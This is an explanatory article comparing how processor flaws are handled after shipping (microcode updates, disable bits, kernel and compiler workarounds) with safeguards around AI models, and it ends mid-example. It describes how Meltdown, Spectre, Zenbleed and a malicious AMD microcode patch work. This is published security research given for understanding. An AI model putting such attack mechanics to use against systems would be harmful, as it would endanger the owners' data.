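# Microcode updates, disable switches and software workarounds for processor flaws, compared with safeguards around AI models

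## What can still be changed after a processor has shipped?

Manufacturers and programmers use microcode updates, disable switches and software workarounds to deal with flaws in processors that people already own. A processor is the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, and nobody can change its transistors and wiring after it leaves the factory. The options for dealing with a flaw depend on which part of the chip contains it. AI developers are in a loosely similar position when they put safeguards around a finished language model.

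### Errata

An erratum is a documented way in which a shipped processor departs from its specification. Vendors publish lists of errata and add to them for as long as they sell the chip. Intel's (2026) specification update for the Core Series 3 processors lists 37 errata, 36 of them marked "No Fix", which means that Intel has no plans to correct them. Many are minor. In one, a pair of counters that track requests to the chip's largest cache count everything twice, and Intel suggests dividing by two. In another, the USB controller sends 15 signals in a burst where the USB standard asks for 16, but the receiving device needs only two. A few are more serious. For example, below 5 °C, with one supply voltage running low, the system may hang as it wakes from a sleep state, and Intel has identified no workaround.

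The database *RemembERR* gathers every public erratum for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022. It has 2,563 entries, but many describe the same bug in successive products, and merging these duplicates left 1,128. Some bugs persisted through eleven generations of chips. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on testing processor designs, puts the total for the two vendors at over 2,600, which probably includes such duplicates. *RemembERR* found no vendor-suggested workaround for 35.9% of the Intel errata and 28.1% of the AMD ones.

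Testing before manufacture misses many of these bugs because they appear only when several conditions occur together. About half of the errata in *RemembERR* require two or more distinct kinds of trigger. *ISAAC* cites one from AMD's Zen 3 family in which the processor may fail to raise an exception that debugging tools rely on if a program writes data across a particular kind of memory boundary under certain internal timing conditions.

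### Fixed circuits and microcode

A processor has to translate each program instruction into control signals for its arithmetic units, registers and memory connections. Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode*, describe two ways of building the decoder that does this. A hardwired decoder is a fixed logic circuit that generates the signals. It is fast, but correcting it means changing the hardware, which makes no economic sense for chips already in use. A microcoded decoder looks up and replays a stored sequence of microinstructions, each of which holds the control information for one clock cycle. This is slower, but the designers can change an instruction's behaviour by changing what the decoder looks up.

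The x86 processors that Intel and AMD make for most PCs and servers use both fixed circuits and microcode. On the AMD chips that Koppe and colleagues reverse-engineered, fixed circuits handle common arithmetic and logical instructions, while microcode handles rare or complicated ones and events such as division by zero. A mistake in ordinary addition on such a chip would therefore be much harder to fix with a microcode update than a mistake in handling division by zero.

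The microcode that comes with a chip is stored in read-only memory, so it is also permanent. To make updates possible, manufacturers added a small patch RAM for replacement microcode and match registers that divert execution to it. Koppe and colleagues suggest that the Pentium's faulty division instruction, discovered in 1994, helped prompt this change. Intel's processors have accepted updates since 1995 and AMD's since 1999.

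### Running ahead, and what it leaves behind

Some of the most expensive flaws of recent years came from speculative execution, which makes processors faster by running instructions on a guess before the processor knows whether the program needs them or allows them. Reading a value from main memory takes around 300 clock cycles of roughly half a nanosecond each. *6.1810 2025 Lecture 23* (2025), the notes to a lecture in an MIT operating systems course, gives the example of a program that fetches a variable x from memory. If x is 1, the program follows a pointer and adds one to what it finds there; otherwise it sets the result to zero. Instead of waiting for x to arrive, the processor might guess that x will be 1 and start on the first path. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, along with any error the abandoned instructions would have caused, and takes the other path. The program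 therefore gets the same answer it would have got without the guess.

The discarded work still leaves a trace in the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip that keeps copies of recently used data, because the processor does not restore the cache to its earlier state when it cancels a wrong guess. A read from the nearest level of cache takes a few cycles, compared with hundreds for main memory. A program can use this difference to find out whether a piece of code uses a memory location that both can reach. It flushes the location from the cache, lets the code run, then times its own read of the location. If the read takes under about 50 cycles, the code probably touched the location, according to the MIT notes. Researchers call this technique Flush+Reload.

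Processors also separate programs by privilege. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in a privileged mode. Ordinary programs run in user mode and must call the kernel for tasks such as opening a file. Page tables enforce much of this separation. They translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory, one block (a page, typically 4 kilobytes) at a time, so two programs can both use address 1000 and reach different data. Each entry also records permissions, including whether user mode may access the page. Until 2018, nearly every operating system listed the kernel's memory in every program's page table and marked it off limits to user mode. This avoided the delay of switching tables whenever a program called the kernel. The kernel's entries usually covered all or most of physical memory, so only a permission mark kept any program from accessing the rest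 of the machine's data.

An indirect branch is a jump to an address that the processor reads from a register or from memory, so the processor has to predict the destination. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), by researchers at Google, gives an example from object-oriented code. A routine calls a method on whatever object it receives, and the address of that method depends on the object's type. After a long run of objects of type A, the processor predicts A's method and starts running it, even if the next object is of type B.

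### Meltdown and Spectre

Researchers published two attacks in January 2018 that turned these features against the machine's owner.

Meltdown lets an ordinary program read the kernel's memory and, through it, the passwords and files of other programs. The program tries to read a byte at a forbidden kernel address. Affected processors check the permission mark, but they pass the byte to the instructions that follow before raising the error. Those instructions use the byte's value to choose one of 256 pages to touch, and the program then uses Flush+Reload to find which page is in the cache. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) tested this signalling step with the value 84, and only page 84 came back quickly. Their full attack needed no software bug and read up to 503 kilobytes a second on Intel processors. According to the MIT notes, however, individual attempts often fail, and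 the rate falls to about 10 bytes a second when the kernel's data is not already in the cache.

A Spectre attacker trains the processor's predictor to guess wrongly, which makes a victim program leak memory that the program itself is allowed to read. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on code that checks whether an index lies inside an array before using it. The attacker supplies valid indexes until the processor expects the check to pass, then supplies one far out of range. The processor runs ahead of the check, reads the secret byte beyond the array, and uses it to choose which location to load into the cache. A second form trains the predictor for an indirect branch, so that the victim briefly jumps to a fragment of its own code that is useful to the attacker. Kocher and colleagues confirmed the flaw on Intel and AMD processors and on ARM-based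 phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm. They also wrote a JavaScript program that read data belonging to the browser running it.

The fault behind Spectre goes deeper than the one behind Meltdown. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) describes Meltdown as a failure of the processor to respect a boundary that the hardware itself enforces. A later chip can close the hole by giving the waiting instructions a dummy value in place of the forbidden one. AMD's processors already did this for kernel memory, and Intel's have done it since a 2018 generation named Whiskey Lake. Canella and colleagues did find a related leak on AMD processors, through an old instruction for checking array bounds. Spectre bypasses rules that exist only in software, such as a program's own check on array bounds, and it exploits prediction that works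 roughly as its designers intended. Spectre is hard to call an erratum, because the published specifications gave no guarantee about what speculation might leave in the cache. Kocher and colleagues argued that the specifications themselves would have to change, so that hardware and software designers could agree on what a processor may leak.

### Where a fix can go

A correction can enter at any of seven levels, which the table lists from the silicon upwards.

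| Level | Who controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New silicon | The chip vendor, and only for chips not yet made | Later Intel processors that withhold kernel data from a Meltdown-style read |
| Microcode | The vendor writes the update; firmware or the operating system loads it | A new control register for speculation, added to Intel chips already in use |
| Register switches | The vendor decides which exist; only privileged software can set them | Two Intel bits that make the processor refuse certain memory accesses that stall the other cores |
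| Firmware (BIOS or UEFI, the code that starts the machine) | The maker of the computer or motherboard | A possible workaround for an Intel chip that hangs when several cores wake at once |
| Operating system | Its developers, and the administrators who install updates | Kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), which takes nearly all kernel memory out of a running program's page table |
| Compiler (the tool that turns source code into instructions) | Compiler developers, and whoever rebuilds the program | The retpoline, a harmless substitute for an indirect branch |
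| Application | The program's own authors | Halving the reading of a counter that counts double |

Few fixes stay on one level. Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance* explains that new capabilities like the speculation register in the second row should leave existing software undisturbed. Software unaware of the register therefore gains little from it, so the operating system has to change as well. Switches can also have errata. In the Core Series 3 list, one of the two bits in the third row may miss some of the accesses it should catch unless software also sets the other bit.

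The firmware normally loads a microcode update at power-on, from a copy in flash memory on the motherboard. Intel recommends that the operating system check soon afterwards for a newer version and load it if there is one. Owners can therefore still get updates after their motherboard maker stops issuing firmware, although Intel warns that some parts of an update work only if the firmware loads it. A reset generally clears the update, so it has to be loaded again. On its support page for Xeon server processors, Intel treats a chip without the correct microcode update as operating out of specification.

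The upper levels can address flaws that the lower ones cannot, but they depend on many more people. A compiler fix protects a program only after someone has rebuilt it and the user has installed the new copy. Intel recommended countering the array-check form of Spectre with LFENCE, an instruction that makes the processor wait until earlier instructions have finished. *You Shall Not Bypass* (2018) points out that the naive way to apply this advice, putting an LFENCE after every conditional branch, gives up much of the benefit of speculation. Otherwise, someone has to find the branches that need one. Canella and colleagues also disputed the assumption that such barriers stop the attack on every make of processor.

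### The counterpart in AI models

The weights of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, are something like a chip's finished circuits. They are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds. A developer can change the weights by retraining the model, whereas a chip vendor cannot change the circuits of a chip in a customer's machine, but a released version of a model normally keeps its weights. Several layers around the weights can still be changed. A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's conversation to instruct the model, for example to discuss only a bank's own products. A classifier is a separate or attached model that scores inputs or outputs so that the operator can block or reroute some of them. In steering, the operator adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the running model's activations, the intermediate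 values it computes on the way to each word.

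## How does a microcode update change a finished chip?

The original microcode is read-only, so an update puts replacement microcode in patch RAM and diverts the processor to it. The x86 instruction MOVS, for example, runs a microcode routine that can copy thousands of bytes of memory when the instruction has a repeat prefix. *Security Analysis of x86 Processor Microcode* (Chen and Ahn, 2014) reproduces AMD's version of this routine. It first checks a count register and stops if the register holds zero. Otherwise it repeats three microinstructions, which read an item from the source, write it to the destination, and subtract one from the count, until the count reaches zero. If the designers had forgotten the first check, the vendor could add it later by diverting the routine's first address to a corrected copy in patch RAM.

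### The first patchable Intel processor

Intel built the patch feature into its P6 design, which it launched in 1995 as the Pentium Pro and later used in the Pentium II. At first it meant the feature only for debugging. After the Pentium's division bug forced Intel to offer replacements for millions of chips, at a cost of up to $475 million, it decided to make the feature usable on chips in customers' machines. This account comes from Gwennap's *P6 Microcode Can Be Patched* (1997), an article in the trade journal Microprocessor Report.

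The P6's patch RAM holds up to 60 microinstructions. When the processor reaches the microcode address in a match register, a single-cycle trap sends it to the patch RAM. According to Chen and Ahn, each match register is paired with a register that holds the address where execution continues. Intel told Gwennap only that there was more than one match register.

An update came as a block of 2,048 bytes. The BIOS wrote the block's memory address into a special register, and the processor then fetched the data from there. The first 48 bytes were a header with the date, the exact version of the chip, and a checksum that let BIOS makers detect a corrupted copy. Intel encrypted the other 2,000 bytes. The patches were usually much smaller, and Intel filled the remaining space with random data to confuse anyone trying to break the encryption. Chen and Ahn later found evidence of this padding. Successive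 updates for the same chip typically differed only in a stretch of 864 or 944 bytes, and a P6 processor still accepted updates after they altered the later bytes.

Part of the block was an initialisation routine, which the processor ran once, immediately after the download. This routine filled in the match registers where necessary and could also reconfigure the chip, for example by turning off a faulty feature. The remaining microcode stayed in the patch RAM, where the match registers could divert execution to it.

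Each stepping, or minor revision of the chip, needed its own block. By September 1997 there were five steppings, so a BIOS that covered them all had to set aside 10 kilobytes, and most BIOS makers included only the latest two or three. Whenever Intel produced a new stepping, it moved the existing patches into the read-only memory, which left the patch RAM free for bugs found later.

### Loading an update on AMD's K8 and K10

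Intel has never published the format of its microcode. The most detailed public account of an update, by Koppe and colleagues, concerns two AMD designs, the K8 and the K10, which AMD released in successive versions between 2003 and 2013. They chose these designs because AMD had not yet protected their updates with strong cryptography. The K7 was AMD's first patchable design, but its update mechanism was defective. AMD kept the update feature secret until 2004, when an anonymous author exposed it by taking apart BIOS updates.

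The researchers had to work out the format by experiment. They wrote a minimal operating system to avoid interference from other programs, and connected each test machine to a small controller that could restart it. To find out which microcode belonged to which instruction, they set a match register to one address in the read-only memory and placed a microinstruction in patch RAM that always crashed the machine. They then ran an instruction, and if the machine crashed, that instruction used the address. They repeated this for every address and every microcoded instruction, at up to 190 tests a minute, with a 12-second delay after each crash. They warn that their findings rest on indirect measurements and that they cannot be sure AMD intended everything they observed.

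On these chips, microcode comes in triads, groups of three 64-bit microinstructions followed by a 32-bit sequence word. The sequence word determines whether the processor continues to the next triad, branches to another, or finishes the instruction. The processor can only address whole triads, so it can't start in the middle of one.

An update file begins with a 64-byte header, which contains the date, the patch's identification number, the number of triads, a checksum, the processor revision for which AMD wrote the patch, and values for eight match registers. The new triads follow. Chen and Ahn describe a further field, an initialisation flag. If it is set, the processor runs the code at a fixed place in the patch RAM as soon as the update has loaded, much as the P6 does with its initialisation routine.

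To load the file, privileged software places it in memory and writes its address to a model-specific register (MSR), a control register that ordinary programs cannot access. The processor verifies the checksum, then copies the triads into patch RAM and the eight values into the match registers. Koppe and colleagues measured this at around 5,000 clock cycles, or a few microseconds. If the processor rejects the file, it raises an error.

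The patch RAM and the read-only memory share one range of addresses. According to Chen and Ahn, the read-only memory typically occupies addresses 0x000 to 0xbff (the prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number), or 3,072 triads. The patch RAM follows directly, from 0xc00 to 0xc3f, and has room for 64 triads, or 192 microinstructions, about 2% of the size of the read-only memory. Because the range is continuous, a patch can return to the original microcode with an ordinary branch and reuse pieces of that microcode.

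Each match register leads to a fixed place in patch RAM. Register 0 leads to the first triad, register 1 to the third, register 2 to the fifth, and so on. A patch longer than two triads therefore has to branch elsewhere if the next register is also in use. The update leaves a register unused by setting it to an address that does not exist.

### A patch that checks the operands of a division

These AMD chips carry out division in microcode. Suppose a chip gives the wrong answer only when a program divides one particular number, A, by another, B. The program would put A in register eax and B in register ebx, then execute the instruction `div ebx`.

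Koppe and colleagues built a patch with the structure that a repair for this kind of flaw would need, though they did not repair such a flaw. The patch intercepts the division, compares the two numbers with two chosen values, and changes the processor's behaviour only if both match.

1. The update sets a match register to 0x7e5, the address of a triad partway through the original division routine.
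2. A program executes `div ebx`. The processor starts the original routine, reaches 0x7e5, and the match register diverts it to patch RAM.
3. The patch compares the numbers with A and B. If both match, it supplies the correct answer and ends the instruction.
4. If they do not match, the patch branches back to the original microcode at 0x7e6, and the routine finishes as usual.

The return address is 0x7e6 because a jump back to 0x7e5 would trigger the match register again, and the processor would loop forever. As a result, the patch always skips one triad of the original microcode. Koppe and colleagues therefore had to find a triad they could skip without visibly changing the result, which they did by branching to one triad after another with known inputs and checking the outputs. AMD's engineers know what each triad does, so they could presumably copy the skipped work into the patch.

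A patch that takes over in the middle of the routine must also preserve the half-finished results in the registers, or the final answer will be wrong. A patch can avoid both problems by intercepting the instruction at its first triad and carrying out all of it in patch RAM, without returning, but this uses more of the 64 triads.

In the version that Koppe and colleagues published, a match made the processor skip one byte of the program and run instructions that an attacker had hidden there, instead of correcting the answer. The researchers also wrote a harmless patch that counted how often a program performed a division.

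Both patches affect every program on the machine, because the match registers work the same way whichever program is running. Every division goes through the comparison, including the great majority that don't involve A and B. The slowdown is small for a rare instruction with a short check, but it can be large if the instruction is common or the check is long.

### From power-on to the operating system

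After every reset, current Intel processors can reload the update before fetching the first instruction of the BIOS. The motherboard's flash memory contains the Firmware Interface Table, which can point to one or more updates, and the processor loads one that fits its model. Intel prefers this method because the flaw may affect the BIOS, including the code that prepares the main memory. If the table contains no suitable update, the BIOS can load one before it prepares the memory.

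On some processors the early load updates only the core that starts the machine, so the firmware has to update the other cores as they wake up. Some features also require a second load of the same update. For Intel's Software Guard Extensions, which set aside protected areas of memory, the second load has to wait until the BIOS has configured the memory, because the update checks that configuration before it enables the feature.

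If the operating system has a newer version of the microcode, Intel advises loading it before starting any applications or virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine). Intel also advises loading it before the system records which features the processor has, because the update may change that list. According to *The Linux Microcode Loader* by Yu, Petkov and Raj, the Linux kernel reads the microcode from a file loaded alongside it at startup and applies it to the first core, then to the rest. It keeps a copy in memory to reapply when the processor wakes from a sleep state.

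How quickly an update reaches a machine this way depends on the operating system's supplier. Chen and Ahn found that Windows stored updates inside its own driver files and could not read the packages that Intel and AMD released. Windows 7 Service Pack 1 contained updates for only three AMD processor revisions.

Each Intel update generally contains everything in the earlier ones for the same chip, so a machine needs only the latest. One update may correct several errata and also add new capabilities, such as the model-specific register for controlling speculation that Intel added to existing chips. An update can add a model-specific register because such a register need not be a physical storage location with its own wiring. Yu and colleagues note that microcode can simulate these registers, so new microcode can make the processor respond to a register number that it previously rejected.

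Some components of an update take effect only at the next warm reset (a restart without cutting the power), even though that reset clears most of the update from the chip.

### Updating a machine while it runs

Server operators often want to avoid a restart, which interrupts everyone using the machine. Linux can load microcode while programs are running, which its developers call late loading, but this has been off by default since kernel version 5.19. Yu and colleagues give several reasons.

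Many processor cores run two threads, or streams of instructions, at once, and the two share the part of the core that receives the update. If one thread loads new microcode, the other gets it too, even if it is halfway through an instruction that the update is replacing. The simulated registers also disappear briefly during the load, and a thread that tries to use one at that point gets an error.

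Linux deals with this by making all the other threads wait in a simple loop until the update is finished. The kernel can hold back ordinary interrupts during this time, but some signals still get through, including reports of hardware faults and urgent interrupts that software cannot block. If one of them interrupts a waiting thread, the thread may run an instruction while the update is changing it.

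Loading an update can also take a long time by a processor's standards. Chen and Ahn measured an average of about 21 million cycles, or some 6 milliseconds at 3.5 GHz, for a successful load on the AMD FX-4100, which uses encrypted updates. Another AMD chip, with unencrypted updates, averaged about 1,100 cycles.

Even if an update is loaded carefully, the new microcode may lack something the old one had. Yu and colleagues give the example of a chip that goes straight from patch 1 to patch 3, when patch 2 has removed a feature that running programs still use. This does no harm at startup, because programs check for features after the update has loaded. But if the update is loaded while the machine is running, known as late loading, a program that checked earlier may fail. According to Intel's guidance, updates generally keep existing capabilities, and Intel will usually announce exceptions.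 The Linux developers nevertheless concluded that there was no way to declare a new update suitable for late loading.

Intel's *Runtime Microcode Update* (2025) proposes a new field in the header of each update, giving the oldest revision from which a machine can be updated without a restart. For example, if revision 10 has the value 6 in this field, the operating system can load it on a running machine that has revision 6 or later, but a machine with revision 5 should wait for a restart. A value of zero means that the update may or may not be suitable, and the operating system can refuse it. This would answer the objection about removed features if Intel fills in the field correctly.

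The same document describes changes to the loading procedure. On many existing processors, at least one thread on every core has to load the update. On the newer ones, a single load could update the whole chip or all the chips in a machine. Another addition, called staging, is meant to shorten the load.

Intel also plans to let administrators go back to an earlier version if the new one makes the machine unstable. At present, once the processor has loaded an update, it refuses any with a lower security version number, so that an attacker who controls the operating system cannot bring back a version with a known hole. Under the new scheme, an administrator could load the update and run the machine for a while before committing to the new number. Until then, the processor would still accept the previous version, provided its number was not below a minimum set by the update. In Intel's example,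 a chip at number 3 loads an update with number 7 and a minimum of 5. The chip moves to 5 immediately, so it cannot return to the version with number 3 even before the administrator commits to 7.

Intel describes these features as preliminary and intended for future products, and it would support going back only to specific earlier versions it had tested.

### Which errata microcode can fix

On the P6, as on AMD's chips, fixed circuits decode most instructions. Koppe and colleagues could intercept only microcoded instructions and were not sure whether any method existed for the others. Gwennap thought this limit mattered less than one might expect, because simple instructions are the least likely to have bugs and manufacturers test them most heavily. The bugs found in specific instructions after production had been in complicated, microcoded ones.

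The Pentium's division instruction was microcoded, yet Intel admitted to Gwennap that patchable microcode could not have fixed its bug. This was the same bug that had persuaded Intel to open up the patch feature. Gwennap gives no technical reason, but in general a microcoded instruction still relies on fixed circuits for its arithmetic, and a patch can change only the steps that use those circuits.

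Space is another constraint. Shortly after the launch of the Pentium II, Intel learned of a bug in the P6's FIST instruction, which converts a number with a fractional part to an integer. FIST is also microcoded, but Intel offered a software workaround instead of a patch and would not say whether a patch had been possible. Gwennap inferred that the patch would have been too big for the 60 available microinstructions, or would have left too little room for later ones. Space is tightest on old steppings, because they need patches for bugs that Intel has already corrected in the read-only memory of newer ones. The available space has probably grown since then. Chen and Ahn found that by 2013 the data in an Intel update could be as large as 16,336 bytes, compared with 2,000 for the P6, although file size is only a rough guide to the size of the patch RAM.

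Gwennap judged in 1997 that updates could not fix a large majority of bugs, even counting as fixable those that the initialisation routine could avoid by turning a feature off. If some part of the processor or its connection to the rest of the computer failed in certain circumstances, the microcode often contained nothing to correct. By then Intel had fixed a handful of P6 bugs with updates, a small percentage of the errata it had published.

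The best available count is from *Patching Processor Design Errors* (Narayanasamy, Carneal and Calder, 2006), which sorts 63 errata for AMD's Athlon 64 and Opteron processors and 109 for Intel's Pentium 4 by the part of the processor at fault. The table gives some of the paper's categories. A few errata belong to more than one.

| Where the error lies | AMD (63 errata) | Pentium 4 (109 errata) |
|---|---|---|
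| Implementation of a particular instruction | 7 (11.1%) | 18 (16.5%) |
| Memory interface, including caches | 11 (17.4%) | 22 (20.2%) |
| Cooperation between several processors | 9 (14.2%) | 6 (5.5%) |
| 64-bit extension | 6 (9.5%) | 12 (11.0%) |
| Power management | 7 (11.1%) | 4 (3.7%) |
| Support for debugging programs | 2 (3.1%) | 12 (11.0%) |
| Handling of exceptions | 4 (6.3%) | 3 (2.7%) |

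Microcode patches are best suited to the errata in the first row, but the row is only a proxy for the number that microcode can fix, and in some respects it overstates that number. It combines microcoded instructions with those decoded by fixed circuits, and even a microcoded instruction may fail for reasons that a patch cannot detect. *Patching Processor Design Errors with Programmable Hardware* (Sarangi, Narayanasamy and colleagues, 2007) describes an AMD instruction called AAM, which produced errors only when the processor's pipeline was in a specific state. A patch could add idle steps to the instruction, but it would have to do so every time the instruction ran, slowing programs to avoid an error that hardly ever occurred. For many other errata, Sarangi and colleagues found it unclear how anyone could write a patch in microcode alone.

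In other respects the first row is too strict. On AMD's chips, microcode also handles exceptions, such as an attempt to divide by zero. If patches could fix every erratum in that category too, the share would rise to at most 17% for AMD and, assuming the Pentium 4 worked the same way, 19% for Intel. Patches that turn features off would raise the share further.

The share may well be higher on recent chips, because microcode does more than it used to. According to Chen and Ahn, its duties include executing the instructions that run virtual machines, saving the processor's state and switching into power-saving modes. Errata are also common in these areas. In *RemembERR*, a database of Intel and AMD errata from 2008 to 2022, the most frequent triggers are writes to configuration registers, changes of power state and power throttling. Over two-thirds of the errata occur inside virtual machines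 or require a special mode that the firmware uses. But the database classifies errata by trigger, context and effect, so it does not show how many the vendors fixed with microcode. The 2006 and 2007 studies don't count these fixes either.

Sarangi and colleagues also criticised existing patches as an inefficient way to handle errata that depend on a subtle combination of events, because such a combination does not correspond neatly to any one instruction. One such erratum involved the repeated forms of MOVS, which copies memory, and STOS, which fills a block of memory with a value. The error arose if a page fault, the exception that signals a failed memory access, occurred while the instruction was running. A patch to the copying routine would run on every copy, even without a page fault.

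They proposed that manufacturers add a programmable detector to each new processor. It would monitor signals from different parts of the chip and act when a specified combination occurred within a specified time, for example by making the processor discard its recent work and run the instructions again. They estimated that this would have dealt with 78% of the AMD errata and 69% of the Pentium 4 errata without any loss of function or speed.

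## What can a switch in a register turn off?

Many errata lie in parts of the processor that microcode does not control, such as the predictors and buffers that make it fast. Designers therefore often add a disable bit, also called a chicken bit, to a control register so that a risky feature can be turned off. If the feature proves faulty after the chip goes on sale, the vendor can tell customers to turn it off instead of recalling the chip.

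A switch works best for turning off optimisations, because programs give the same results without them. A processor that stopped predicting branches would still run every program correctly, but it would wait at each branch until it had worked out which instruction came next. Intel's P6 design already had such switches in the 1990s. Gwennap named instruction buffers, load and store buffers and branch prediction as features that might malfunction, and reported that the initialisation routine in a microcode update could turn off many such features through a special register. The processor would then work properly, though often more slowly.

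Engineers can use a disable bit once they know which feature contains the flaw, without working out every sequence of events that triggers it. Turning the feature off stops every program from reaching the flaw, but it also takes the feature away from everyone who benefited from it, including people who would never have run into the flaw.

### Who can set a disable bit

A disable bit is available only if designers wired it into the circuits or the vendor added it later with a microcode update, which is possible because microcode can simulate a model-specific register (MSR).

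Ordinary programs usually can't write to these registers. The firmware may set the bits at power-on, or the operating system's kernel may set them later, either for the whole machine or while one particular program is running. Asahi Linux is a volunteer project that adapts the Linux operating system to computers with Apple's own processors. Its bootloader, the program that prepares the machine for Linux, applies chicken bit settings so that the main processor works correctly, according to Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2021).

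On the M4 and later chips, Apple's firmware sets the chicken bits itself and then locks the registers. This saves the bootloader some work, but Linux can no longer change the settings. On the M1 to M3, one of these bits controls whether a processor core keeps its state, including the contents of its registers, while it waits for work. The Arm specification requires a waiting core to keep its state, but an M4 core loses it, which crashes whatever was running. Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a new kernel option that works around this by making idle cores run an empty loop during early startup, until Linux has loaded a driver that saves the state before each wait.

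### Zenbleed and AMD's Zen 2 processors

Zenbleed is a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors that lets one program read data belonging to others on the same core. Tavis Ormandy, a researcher at Google, reported it to AMD in May 2023 and published it that July.

The flaw involves vector registers, which hold up to 256 bits each on these chips. Programs use them for heavy arithmetic and for everyday jobs such as copying memory or measuring the length of a piece of text, so passwords and encryption keys pass through them constantly. The processor keeps a pool of storage for the registers and a table showing which part of the pool each one is using. When a program sets the upper half of a register to zero, the processor sets a flag in the table, called the z-bit, instead of storing zeros, and releases the storage for other uses.

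A problem arises if the processor runs the zeroing instruction, `vzeroupper`, on a wrong guess. It undoes the instruction by clearing the z-bit, but by then it may have given the storage to something else. The program's register now appears to contain whatever is there, which may be part of another program's data. Ormandy's *Zenbleed* compares this to a common software bug in which a program returns a block of memory to the system and then keeps using it.

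To cause the leak, an attacker's program must trigger an optimisation that merges parts of registers, make the processor assign new storage, and then cause a wrong guess about a `vzeroupper`, all within a precise time window. Ormandy's best version leaked about 30 kb per core per second, which he considered fast enough to catch passwords as people logged in. The attack needs no special privileges. Everything running on a core shares the same pool of storage, so the attack can read data from other virtual machines, and running only one thread per core does not prevent it.

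Ormandy found the flaw by generating random programs and running each one with and without extra instructions that forced the processor to finish earlier work before continuing. Both versions should have produced the same output, so a difference pointed to a hardware fault.

AMD fixed the flaw with a microcode update, but most owners could not get it at first. SBA Research's *Stopping Zenbleed (CVE-2023-20593) on Windows* (2023) noted that AMD did not plan to provide updates for many of its processors until November or December. In the meantime, owners could set bit 9 of a model-specific register (MSR) named DE_CFG. On Linux, an administrator could do this with one command, which reads the register on a single core, sets bit 9 to 1 and writes the result to every core. The procedure on Windows was more complicated.

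Operating system developers disagreed about whether the kernel should set the bit for everyone. Linux version 5.15.122 set it automatically. On a FreeBSD (2023) mailing list, a developer called it silly to put the workaround into the kernel when AMD recommended the microcode update, and gave administrators a command to run instead. A later change to the Linux kernel removed a check on the processor model, and the kernel then set the bit erroneously after loading microcode on a running machine. *x86/CPU/AMD* (Allen, 2024) restored the restriction to Zen 2.

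Nobody outside AMD seems to have known exactly what the bit did. On a programming forum, Unlikus asked about its consequences, and a commenter replied that AMD's manual for this processor family omitted the register. Ormandy warned only that setting the bit might reduce performance somewhat.

The available measurements are limited. A user of the Openwall (2023) security mailing list compiled a large program in 5 minutes 37 seconds before the change and 5 minutes 25 seconds after it. He called the test very unscientific, and the speed-up is probably noise, but it suggests that the change slowed this job little, if at all. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zenbleed Vulnerability Fix Tested* reported a 15% performance drop in some applications and no effect on games. An average over all programs would therefore be a poor guide to how much performance a particular owner lost.

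### Intel's withdrawal of transactional memory

Intel's Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX) were meant to help threads share data. Suppose two threads update accounts in the same table. To stop them from interfering, the programmer usually protects the table with a lock. The second thread then waits until the first has finished, even if they are changing different accounts. With TSX, both threads can run at the same time. The processor treats each update as a transaction and checks for conflicts. If there are none, it makes each thread's changes visible all at once. If both threads touch the same account, it cancels at least one of the transactions.

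Programs can use TSX in two ways. Hardware Lock Elision is a prefix added to ordinary locking instructions, and processors without TSX can run the same code. Restricted Transactional Memory has its own instructions, XBEGIN and XEND, which start and finish a transaction. Because any transaction may fail, Intel requires programs using these instructions to include a fallback that works without them, such as taking the lock. This requirement later made it possible to withdraw the feature without breaking such programs.

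Intel withdrew TSX in stages.

- **2014:** Intel turned TSX off in its Haswell chips, which had introduced it a year earlier, and in some Broadwell chips. It had disclosed an erratum that could cause "unpredictable system behaviour", according to Vumetric's *Intel sticks another nail in the coffin of TSX* (2021).
- **2018:** Intel found a problem with memory ordering, the order in which one core's writes become visible to others. A microcode update for Skylake and several later designs disabled the lock prefix completely. It also made XBEGIN transactions fail in two protected modes of the processor, but left them working elsewhere.
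- **2021:** A further update made every XBEGIN transaction fail by default on many Core processors from the sixth generation onwards.

As a side effect, the 2018 update made one of the processor's four general-purpose counters unreliable. Developers use these counters to find out why a program is slow. Intel (2021) explains that the update also added a register, TSX_FORCE_ABORT. Setting its lowest bit made all XBEGIN transactions fail, and the counter then worked correctly again. By default, Linux set the bit while a developer was using that counter to study a program that used transactions. Profiling such a program could therefore slow it down, which is a problem when the aim is to measure its speed.

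After the 2021 update, the counter was reliable and the register's lowest bit was permanently 1. Another bit could turn transactions back on, but Intel restricted this to software development because the memory-ordering problem would return. Intel's microcode for Downfall, a later flaw, also included an opt-out bit.

By default, the updated processors still list TSX among their features, so an older program may try a transaction that fails and then use its fallback each time. Intel added a flag that newer software can check to avoid these attempts, and the operating system can also remove TSX from the list. Red Hat's *Guidance on Intel TSX impact on OpenStack guests* warns that moving a running virtual machine between servers may fail if operators explicitly turn TSX off on only some of the servers.

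Red Hat describes the 2021 update as a precaution against future security flaws. Researchers had already found TSX Asynchronous Abort, a data leak involving failed transactions, in 2019. Red Hat adds that removing TSX spares some servers the slowdown caused by defences against that leak, so servers that never used transactions could run faster.

Programs that did use a disabled feature could lose a lot of speed. Slashdot's *Intel To Disable TSX By Default On More CPUs With New Microcode* (2021) quotes a news report that cites earlier Intel figures, according to which TSX made some workloads about 40% faster and database benchmarks four to five times as fast. Losing a 40% speedup makes a program about 29% slower, and losing a fourfold speedup makes it 75% slower. Intel was promoting TSX, and its figures describe favourable cases. Its support page says only that workloads which benefited from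 TSX "might experience a change in performance".

### Speculative store bypass

A processor often reaches a memory read before it has worked out the address of an earlier write. It can wait, or it can predict that the addresses differ and read immediately. If the prediction is wrong, the processor gets an old value and has to repeat the read. Speculative store bypass is an attack that uses the old value before the processor corrects it.

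Intel's *Speculative Execution Side Channel Mitigations* (2018), a guide for software developers, gives an example with a secret key K, a harmless value M and a variable X that holds an address.

1. The attacker arranges for X to contain the address of K.
2. Later, the program writes the address of M to X. The processor has not yet worked out that this write goes to X.
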